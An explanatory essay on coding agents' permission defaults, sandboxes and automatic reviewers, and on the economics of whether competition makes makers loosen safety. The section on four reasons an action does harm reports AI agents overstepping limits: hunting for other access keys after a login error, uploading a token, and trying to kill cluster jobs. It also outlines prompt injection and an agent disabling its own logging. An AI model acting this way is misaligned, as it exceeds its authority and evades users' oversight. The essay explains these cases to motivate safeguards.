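# Do market incentives make AI coding agents safe? Competition, security and default permissions

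## What is a coding agent, and what does its permission default decide?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and reach the network to finish a programming task. Older coding assistants suggested lines of code for the programmer to use, whereas an agent carries out the task itself, often on the programmer's own machine and with whatever passwords and access keys that machine holds. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot from Microsoft. Each has settings that control what the agent may do without asking for approval. The permission default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it, and the company that makes the agent chooses it.

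### One task, from request to finished change

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes a programmer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model can only produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software, called the harness, to carry out one action. The first tool call here is a command to run the project's tests. The harness checks the call against the user's settings, runs it and returns the output, which shows that three tests failed. The model next issues calls to read two files, then to edit one of them and rerun the tests. This time all three pass. The loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, which here tells the user that the bug is fixed. A bigger job works the same way, with dozens of calls.

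Any check on a tool call happens after the model proposes it and before it runs. If the user or the harness refuses the call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore does not by itself end the task, and the next attempt may need checking too.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that Codex adds the output of each tool call to the prompt and then queries the model again. If the tool fetched a web page, the prompt now contains text written by the page's author alongside the user's request.

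Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the agent can run any command the user could. Some of the damage this could cause is easy to repair, because Claude Code copies each file before editing it and the user can restore the copy. It makes no such copy of a remote database or a live website.

### What an action can reach, and who must agree to it

Products combine two separate controls. One is the sandbox, which uses the operating system or a container to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach. The other determines who, if anyone, must agree before an action runs. The user may decide through an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses the proposed action. Or a second model, called an automatic reviewer, may decide in the user's place. In bypass mode, actions run with no prompt and no reviewer. Products give this mode names like "full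 access", "allow all", "run everything" or "YOLO".

Installing a package shows why the difference matters. JavaScript programmers mostly fetch other people's code with npm, a tool that GitHub runs. The command `npm install` downloads a package and everything it depends on, and for years it also ran any set-up scripts they included. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes how an attacker used this against axios, a popular library for web requests. The attacker published a harmless package, replaced it eighteen hours later with a version that carried malware, and made a tampered release of axios depend on it. Anyone who installed that release got the malware automatically.

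Suppose, then, that an agent decides it needs a new package and proposes `npm install`. What happens depends on both controls.

| Who must agree | Sandbox with no network access | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The command needs the network, so a prompt appears. A yes lets it through; a no goes back to the model. | A prompt appears. After a yes, the installation can reach everything the user can. |
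| An automatic reviewer | The request to use the network goes to the second model instead of the user. | The second model judges the command. After a yes, the installation can reach everything the user can. |
| Nobody | The installation fails, and the agent has to manage without the package. | The installation runs at once and can reach everything the user can. |

Codex's standard preset matches the top left cell. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent may edit files and run commands inside the project folder but must ask for network access. Sending those requests to the automatic reviewer doesn't change these limits; OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The cloud version of Codex avoids the dilemma by installing the listed packages first, with the network on, then removing any stored secrets and starting the agent offline.

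According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's reviewer by default lets the agent install packages that the project's files already list, and blocks commands that download a script from the web and immediately run it. Neither rule covers a package that the agent has just chosen itself, so the reviewer has to judge whether to allow it.

The names of these settings are a poor guide to which protections they remove. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that "Allow all" removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox if the user has turned it on. "Full access" in Codex removes both. A sandbox also doesn't cover everything an agent does. Bolin writes that Codex applies its sandbox to the tool that runs shell commands and leaves tools from outside suppliers to enforce their own limits. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the folder the user is working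 in, because the sandbox lets it change that folder.

### Four reasons an action can do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, taking actions that are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching the machine's settings and files for other access keys that might work.

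A coding agent may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. For example, it might wipe a database that it thinks is a test copy but that the whole team is using.

The third reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. A file in a downloaded project might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a certain address "for validation". The agent reads the file during its ordinary work and sends the passwords.

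Last, the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent might switch off the logging of its own actions to escape notice. Before Anthropic made automatic review its default, its engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice but tested each new model for it.

The line between overeagerness and error is not sharp. Another agent in Anthropic's examples, told to "cancel my job", searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. This could have been too much initiative or a wrong guess, and the difference would hardly matter to the job's owner. Anthropic attributes several past incidents to overeagerness, including one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal cluster and another in which an agent tried to alter a production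 database. These examples come from Anthropic's internal log, which covers its own staff. They presumably encounter fewer hostile files than the public does, so the examples are weak evidence of how common prompt injection is elsewhere.

The cause affects which control helps. A sandbox with no network access stops a shell command from sending the passwords out, whatever the reason for sending them. A permission prompt or a reviewer works only if a person or model recognises the action as harmful, which is hard with an overeager action because it looks like sensible problem-solving taken a step too far.

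### Why the default matters more than the menu

Research on defaults suggests that a maker's choice of default matters even when users can pick any combination of these settings. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites a study by Madrian and Shea of a company retirement plan, which 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default and 50% when they had to sign up. It also describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. So most participants were willing to donate, but a default of "no" was enough to hold many of them back.

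A review of 58 such studies, with 73,675 participants, found a sizeable average effect. Columbia Business School's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarizes the finding as people choosing the preselected one of two options about 27 percent more often. But the effect varies widely between studies, and White notes that recent work has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early examples.

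Programmers may also be a special case, because changing settings is part of their job. Many users worked around Claude Code's default when it still asked before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

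But those users were escaping a default that interrupted them dozens of times a day, and a permissive default gives nobody a daily reason to reconsider it. With npm, for example, users could always turn off set-up scripts, which very few packages need, yet the scripts kept running on most people's machines because they ran by default. Two rival tools, pnpm and Bun, blocked them by default before npm did. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the change for npm version 12, in July 2026, after which such scripts ran only if the user had explicitly allowed them. If this pattern carries over to agents, users will leave a cautious default for looser settings but mostly keep a permissive one.

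The new npm default also partly protects an agent's user. However, an agent free to run any command can run the one that approves a script. A malicious package can also do harm without a set-up script if the agent later runs a program that uses it.

A default also lets a maker change how an agent behaves on many machines at once. When Anthropic moved Claude Code to automatic review in August 2026, the change applied to new sessions on individual and small-team plans for users who had not chosen a mode. Those who had chosen one kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. In a company, an administrator may choose the mode for all staff instead.

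### Who makes the agents, and what they charge for

Anthropic sells Claude Code by subscription to individuals (Pro, Max and Ultra) and organisations (Team and Enterprise). It also charges by usage for customers who connect to its models directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT subscriptions. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Codex manual* listed these at $8, $20 and from $100 a month, with higher limits at higher prices and credits for sale to customers who wanted more. Microsoft's GitHub charges companies a fee for each employee who has Copilot, plus a charge for usage. Copilot's Autopilot mode, which works on its own until it judges the task complete, uses the customer's paid credits as chat does. Google and the code editor Cursor offer competing agents.

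When a customer pays by usage, the maker earns nothing while the agent waits for someone to click "approve". Under a flat subscription, every extra tool call costs the maker money until the user reaches a limit and upgrades, and the maker needs the subscriber to find the agent useful enough to renew. Neither way of charging directly rewards interrupting the user. Automatic review also costs money, because each check requires running the reviewing model, and the maker decides who pays for it. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on most of its plans for these checks a week before it made them the default.

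Users also gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use automatic review complete about 25% more pull requests (finished changes submitted to a project) than those who do not, though this may be because the keenest users turned it on first.

A coding agent's mistakes can harm people other than its user. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude Code tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. The automatic reviewer blocked it. Otherwise the damage would have reached well beyond the person running the session, but the agent's maker, its user and the owners of the ruined work would all have been the same company, which would have had every reason to prevent a repeat. Outside Anthropic, they are usually different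 parties. The maker sets the default, the user gains the speed, and the loss may fall on the user, the user's employer, or strangers whose data the employer holds. Does a maker that bears only part of the loss still have enough reason to prevent it when a rival's agent is faster and asks less often?

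## Why might a company make its agent less safe than its customers and the public would want?

A company that adds a safeguard to its agent pays the whole cost, but some of the losses the safeguard prevents would have fallen on other people. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing them.

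### The maker's share of the loss

Cash machines were an early example of how liability affects security. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. As the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recounts in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, so they had much less fraud.

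A maker of coding agents may lose money on a safeguard that would benefit society, because the maker bears only part of the loss from an incident. Suppose a safeguard costs the maker c per customer per year and lowers each customer's yearly probability of an incident by d. Let L be the total loss from one incident, whoever bears it, and let s be the fraction of that loss that falls on the maker through lost sales, refunds, repairs or damages. The safeguard prevents an expected yearly loss of dL per customer, so society gains if dL > c. The maker saves only sdL, so it gains only if sdL > c.

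In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard costs the maker $60 per customer each year and lowers each customer's yearly probability of a $200,000 incident by 0.2 percentage points. It therefore prevents $400 of expected loss per customer each year, far more than it costs. But the maker adopts it only if s, the maker's share of that loss, is above 15%. If s is 5%, the safeguard saves the maker only $20 per customer, so the maker leaves it out.

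The maker's incentive to add the safeguard depends on who bears the other 95% of the loss. Suppose that customers bear 55% and strangers bear 40%. The safeguard is then worth $220 a year to each customer. A customer who knew this would pay up to that much more for the safer agent, which is more than three times the maker's $60 cost. A maker may therefore have good reason to prevent its customers' losses even if it never pays for them directly, provided that customers know what they are buying.

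Strangers have no such influence, because they are not party to the sale. If customers bear 5% of the loss and strangers 90%, the safeguard saves the maker $20 and each customer $20. Together they would not pay $60 for it, however well informed they were. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian pointed out in 2000 that people who would happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. In the same year, according to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram likened connecting an insecure computer to the internet to burning coal, since in both cases other people bear some of the harm. A coding agent can create this problem if an attacker uses it to steal a programmer's key for publishing software, because most of the victims would be people who later install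 the tampered software.

A company may also give too little weight to disasters it could never pay for, because it cannot lose more than it has. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

### What customers cannot see

Customers will pay for a safer agent only if they can recognise one. If one agent had a 0.3% yearly chance of a serious incident and another had a 0.5% chance, a customer who used each for a year would most likely see no incident from either. But the customer could tell within an hour which one stops more often to ask for approval.

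*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained what can happen to a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Anderson gives a simple example. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, the price falls to $1,000 and the good cars stay off the market.

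With more grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, owners offer only cars of quality below p. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

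Akerlof's argument about used cars also applies when sellers can choose the quality of what they sell, as makers of coding agents can. When buyers judge a product by the average of its market, all the sellers share most of the reward for one seller's good quality. A maker that halves its incident rate pays the whole cost but only slightly improves the reputation of coding agents in general, including its rivals'. The market for agents has not collapsed, because customers can see much of what they pay for, such as how quickly an agent finishes a task. The theory therefore supports a narrower prediction, that makers will compete on what customers can see and economise on the rest.

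A company may not know how safe its own agent is. Askell and colleagues point out that AI systems are hard to test because nobody can try every possible input. They add that an overconfident company will spend too little on safety, even if its customers would reward it for spending more.

Better information can help people avoid poor AI systems. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could make decisions themselves or hand each one to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when poor ones were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little from experience. Others saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which determined how well it coped with new cases. This helped them avoid poor systems,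 enough to offset a doubling in their number. Participants who saw both accuracy and data quality also avoided poor systems, but handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the systems they chose were right 90% of the time.

This suggests that even one rough safety score would help buyers of coding agents, and that a full technical report might not help much more. But the participants were choosing systems for accuracy, which affects every task. A safety score would describe events that most customers never experience, so customers might give it less attention.

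Someone would also have to produce the score. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, the seller pays for the evaluation. Anderson argues that sellers therefore looked for the least demanding evaluator. Akerlof describes other remedies. A guarantee raises s by moving the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again.

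### Why insecure products can win

Anderson explains why a company would knowingly release a product before it is secure, which hidden quality does not explain. The explanation starts with network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Programmers wrote software for Windows because it had many users, and the software attracted more users. Software also costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so a company can win by releasing an insecure product before a competitor releases a secure one. Anderson describes this philosophy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational.

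Security also made work harder for the programmers whose applications drew people to Windows. A company trying to attract those programmers had a reason to leave out strict access controls or make them easy to bypass.

Coding agents probably have weaker network effects than Windows did. A programmer can run two agents on the same project and drop one without moving any files, although a company that has trained its staff on one product will find it harder to leave. Weak network effects reduce the advantage of being first, but they also let customers leave quickly when an agent annoys them. Strict security inconveniences programmers most, and they are now the paying customers.

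### What rivals add

Some of the $60 in the example may be profit lost when customers leave for a faster product. Suppose the safeguard costs $15 per customer to run, and the other $45 is profit lost to a rival whose agent interrupts less. If every maker adopts the safeguard, customers have no faster agent to switch to, and c falls to $15. A maker that bears 5% of the loss then spends $15 to save $20, so it is better off than if no maker had the safeguard.

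That does not guarantee that makers will add the safeguard. The table shows how one maker's yearly profit per customer changes in a market with two makers, compared with when neither has the safeguard. It assumes that every dollar one maker loses when customers leave goes to the other.

| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Maker adopts it | +$5 | −$40 |
| Maker does not | +$45 | $0 |

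Whatever the rival does, the maker earns $40 more by leaving out the safeguard. Both makers therefore leave it out and earn $0, although each would have earned $5 if both had adopted it. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has an incentive not to.

A maker in this position might break even a promise to adopt the safeguard, because it earns an extra $40 by leaving the safeguard out while its rival keeps it. The incentive to adopt is stronger if customers come to expect the safeguard once both agents have it, so that dropping it attracts nobody. The +$45 in the table then becomes $0, and a maker that is sure its rival will adopt the safeguard does best to adopt it too. If p is the probability that the rival adopts, the maker gains on average from adopting only if 5p − 40(1 − p) is above zero, which requires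 p to be above 89%.

With the same numbers, competition is to blame only when s is between 3.75% and 15%. In that range, the makers would all prefer to have the safeguard, but competition keeps it out. Below 3.75%, the safeguard saves the maker less than $15, so even a company with no rivals would leave it out. Above 15%, each maker adopts it whatever the others do. Society's case for the safeguard is also stronger than the $60 suggests, because society loses nothing when a customer moves from one maker to another, though it does lose any time that users spend on extra interruptions.

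Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust their rivals to do the same (a higher p), when they gain more if everyone cooperates (the $5), and when they lose less by cooperating alone (the $40). It also helps if a company gains little by refusing to cooperate while others do (the $45) and if everyone suffers badly when nobody cooperates (the $0 would then be a loss). Repeated dealings help too, because a company can punish a rival that stops cooperating, provided it can see what the rival does. A maker can easily see that a rival has changed its permission default, but it can't easily see that the rival has weakened the model that reviews the agent's actions.

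Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. They accept that AI companies may gain little by being first, since later entrants can learn from their rivals' mistakes. They present their account as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

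### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

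Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n when there are n teams. It stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the added risk, at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so worries less about the risk of a disaster if it does.

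The model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every row. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows where the others stand, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing can't tell that the race is close. Less enmity greatly lowers the risk, from 60% to 20% for five uninformed teams when e is halved. More teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

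*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* replies to the finding about information. It uses a related model to show that companies will compete harder and cut corners if they discover they are level, but will compete less if they discover they are far apart. In both the reply and its published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

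Coding agents do not fit this kind of race well. The contest has no finish line, several companies can profit at once, and a leaked password does not ruin every company in the market. The effect of μ probably does carry over, though. When μ is low, a team gains a lot of ground by cutting safety, so it cuts more. A maker should likewise be more tempted to remove a safeguard that noticeably slows its agent than one that users barely notice.

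More recent models relax some of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race when that risk is low, but when it is high they hold back out of self-interest, without any agreement or law. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

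As a simplified case, suppose that full-speed progress by both companies raises each one's profits by 20% a year and that safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research then cuts each company's profit growth to 10% a year, which is worth at least as much as racing only if racing brings a yearly risk of disaster of about 10% or more. Ordinary incidents with coding agents pose a far smaller risk to the makers' survival, so Fudenberg and Koh's model gives little reason to expect restraint unless an incident might close the whole market. Restraint also becomes harder in their model if companies can hide their progress, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

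In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies increases the share devoted to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for profit, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Removing the contest would leave the other two in place. Similarly, a coding-agent company with no rivals still ignores most of the loss when s is small.

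Competition can also make a company wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can cause companies to release AI too early, but that companies may instead hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A company might, for example, let a competitor be the first to replace approval prompts with an automatic reviewer. Early release becomes more likely as the companies' technology becomes more alike.

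The evidence is mixed on whether falling behind makes a company take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states, and in it a country that is behind may avoid a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the country is not very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a repeated race where risky choices brought faster progress but also built up risk for whoever made them, and participants who fell behind tended to take more risks. Companies have more time to think than those participants did, and more to lose, so this result is only a hint that the makers with the fewest customers will loosen their default permissions first.

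### The case that safety sells

So far, safety has been something that a company gives up speed to get. For coding agents, the opposite may often be true.

Askell and colleagues note that reputation gives a company a reason to keep its customers safe if it expects to deal with them for years, because customers who learn of an accident can buy elsewhere. Subscriptions make leaving easy. A customer who pays $100 a month and leaves for a year after a $200,000 incident costs the maker $1,200, or 0.6% of the loss. But if a business with 25 programmers on that plan leaves for a year, the maker loses $30,000, or 15% of the loss, which is enough for it to adopt the safeguard on its own. If the business stays away for three years, or if others hear of the incident and leave too, the maker's share of the loss, s, rises well above 15%. That share could therefore be large without any lawsuit, depending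 on whether customers blame the agent and whether they leave.

Competition can strengthen this pressure, because customers can switch to a rival. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it and pay for their own products' accidents. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that lowers its accident costs can take business from its rivals, so the reduction is worth more to the firm than to the industry as a whole. For four firms with very similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that it is worth three times as much.

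Tsoy's firms invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profits, but this could still be too little for the public, since those profits leave out harm to strangers. Tsoy also assumes that the firms bear the accident costs themselves, whereas the maker of a coding agent may not, and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, so the firms don't have to choose between safety and speed. Even under these assumptions, the company that supplies the model may invest too little, because the firms do not pay it for all the benefit they receive.

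A better argument for coding agents is that some safeguards make them more useful. An agent that can run only in a sandbox, or under a reliable automatic reviewer, does not need to ask its user about every command, so the user can do something else while it works. If such a safeguard costs $15 to run but brings in $40 of extra profit from customers who value that freedom, then c is −$25. The maker adopts it even if s is zero and it does not care about incidents.

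Sukwoong Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gives a reason why buyers might reward this. In Choi's model, a company decides how widely to use an AI system and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but the company gets the benefit only by giving it access to more data and systems, which makes any breach more damaging. If the company chooses its security spending to maximise profit, its best level of use works out as:

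use = capability + readiness + 1 − 2√(severity × capability)

Readiness measures how well the company can put AI to work, and severity measures how much damage a breach does at a given level of access. With readiness at 5 and severity at 4, raising the model's capability from 1 to 4 lowers the company's use of AI from 3 to 2, because the added danger outweighs the added productivity. Use recovers to 3 only when capability reaches 9. If better controls lower severity from 4 to 1 while capability stays at 4, use triples from 2 to 6. A maker that charges by usage would therefore profit from building those controls into its agent.

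Choi limits the argument to buyers who face large losses and cannot yet separate what an AI system can do from what it has permission to reach. Better controls also don't necessarily reduce harm. In the example, the company's expected loss from breaches rises from 8 to 12 because it uses much more AI. The company accepts this because its profits rise by more, but people outside the company who bear part of the loss may object.

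Whether a safeguard makes an agent more convenient to use also depends on what it replaces. An automatic reviewer saves time for a programmer who would otherwise answer dozens of prompts a day, but it can only add delay and block actions for one who runs the agent in bypass mode, as many Claude Code users did.

Finally, users will let an agent work unsupervised if they believe it is safe, whether or not it is. Makers who want sales therefore have a reason to build safeguards that inspire confidence. Whether those safeguards work affects sales only to the extent that customers eventually find out.

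### What each theory predicts

These theories can all be partly right, because safeguards differ in their costs and in whose losses they prevent. But the theories predict different behavior by makers.

| Theory | What makers should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers bear only part of the loss | Prevent harm to paying customers before harm to strangers | Makers spend heavily to protect strangers without pressure from customers or the law |
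| Customers cannot see safety | Compete on speed and convenience, and publish few safety figures that customers could compare | Customers pay more for agents with better measured safety |
| Rivals force each other to cut safety | Loosen defaults soon after a rival does, and welcome rules that bind everyone | A maker tightens its default alone and keeps its customers |
| Safety and capability sell together | Remove prompts only when a sandbox or reviewer can take their place | Makers remove prompts and put nothing in their place |

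Agents could show fewer permission prompts whether competition is eroding safety or the market is rewarding it, so the order in which companies loosen defaults and add safeguards is better evidence. If competition is eroding safety, companies should loosen defaults first and add safeguards later, perhaps after an incident. If safety helps to sell agents, the safeguards should come first.

Another test is how a maker sets its agent's automatic reviewer. Making the reviewer stricter usually lowers its miss rate (the share of harmful or unauthorised actions it lets through) but raises its false-block rate (the share of legitimate actions it stops). Users notice every false block, but most will never see a miss. A maker that only wants users to feel able to leave the agent unattended will therefore work mainly on reducing false blocks, whereas one that expects to pay for incidents, or to lose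 customers over them, will accept some extra false blocks to lower the miss rate.

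## How have the default permissions of the main coding agents changed?

In March 2026, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all required the user's approval by default before an agent took any action that could do much harm. By November, Anthropic had changed Claude Code's default so that an automatic reviewer made that decision, and Cursor recommended the same approach. Codex and Copilot still required the user's approval by default, but both now offered an automatic reviewer as an alternative.

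### Claude Code

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in 2025, the agent asked for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. Settings files still use the name `default`, though most sessions no longer start in this mode.

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, its automatic reviewer, as an option. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers and those using the models through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By November, interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code started in auto mode on every plan and with every provider, in version 2.1.283 or later.

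Some sessions still start in Manual mode. These include unattended runs, where a script or another program starts Claude Code and nobody is there to answer a prompt. In these runs, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval, unless the programmer has approved it in advance or chosen auto mode. Anthropic tightened this default after loosening the main one. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, for example when the user had turned off usage reporting. Sessions with older models that don't support auto mode also start in Manual. So do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, though they can still switch to auto mode or even bypass mode.

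Auto mode is stricter than Manual for some users. A programmer may have written a rule that lets any Python command run without a prompt, and a Python command can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules and sends the commands to the reviewer, so the new default added a check for that programmer. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user once the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But auto mode encourages the model to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant, so a user who switches sees fewer questions unrelated to security as well as fewer permission prompts.

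The default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, regardless of which Claude model is doing the work, except in some kinds of session. In recent versions, Anthropic's servers can run the review. Claude Code blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict.

Anthropic has also made Manual mode easy to leave. Since version 2.1.247, the prompt for a shell command has included the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and a user who approves a plan sees auto mode as the first choice. Either choice applies only to the current session. Bypass mode is harder to enter by accident. If a project downloaded from a stranger has a settings file that selects bypass mode, the session starts in Manual mode instead.

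According to Anthropic's guide in July 2026, the sandbox was still off by default, covered shell commands but not the agent's own file tools, and worked on Windows only inside Microsoft's Linux environment. A default session therefore relied mainly on the reviewer's judgement to stop commands that would do damage outside the project.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow within about a week, for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. The change extends automatic review to people who may never have used a command line.

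### Codex

OpenAI has barely changed its default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide from May 2026, Codex works inside its sandbox and asks the user when it needs to go outside it, for example to use the network.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds some details from June. In a folder without version control, where there is no saved history to restore, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Even in the normal mode, the sandbox protects the `.git` folder, which holds a project's history, from changes. Commands run offline, but the agent can still search the web. By default, its results come from an index that OpenAI maintains, not from live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions where the agent will read them. In full access mode, search uses live pages by default, so a user who turns off the prompts and the sandbox also loses this protection.

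OpenAI did change the alternatives to the default. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that users previously had to choose between the default, with its frequent prompts, and full access, with no oversight. In late April 2026 OpenAI released auto-review, its own automatic reviewer, as a third option. Trębacz and colleagues called it "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer.

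Several later sources show that this still held in the autumn. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an `--approve-for-me` option that OpenAI added to the command-line version in August. The option hands approvals to the automatic reviewer, so it would be unnecessary if the reviewer already handled them by default. In September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language help page, advised starting most tasks with "Ask for approval". In the ChatGPT desktop app, users had to enable auto-review in the settings before it appeared in the permissions menu, and then still had to select it. In November, Visual Studio Code's documentation still described Codex's default preset as one that asks before using the internet or leaving the project folder, and listed auto-review as a separate choice.

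Some of OpenAI's other changes made Codex stricter. The August release that added `--approve-for-me` also stopped Codex from using credentials in projects that the user had not marked as trusted. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI finished removing `--full-auto`, an option that ran the agent in its sandbox with no approval prompts. The help text had never listed the option, but many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. Another change made the sandbox on Linux and Windows "fail closed", so that it blocks a forbidden path where it might previously have let a command through. Vaughan writes an independent blog, but cites numbered changes to Codex's public code.

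### Cursor

Cursor quickly went further than OpenAI. On May 22, 2026, according to its *Run Modes*, Cursor deprecated "Ask Every Time", the mode in which the agent asked before each action. New users could no longer choose it. They could get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist mode, which runs only listed actions without asking, and leaving the list empty. But they had to know that, and White's examples of how defaults affect behaviour suggest that many would not bother.

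A week later, on May 29, Cursor released Auto-review as the "recommended default". This may not mean that every new installation starts in that mode, but Cursor presents it as the normal setup and describes it as the safest useful one for most people.

Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the order of checks. Actions on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits. All other actions go to an automatic reviewer, which can allow the action, tell the agent to try another approach or ask the user. If the reviewer blocks an action and the agent still considers it right, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. Most commands therefore never reach the reviewer, and the user is asked about only a few of those that do.

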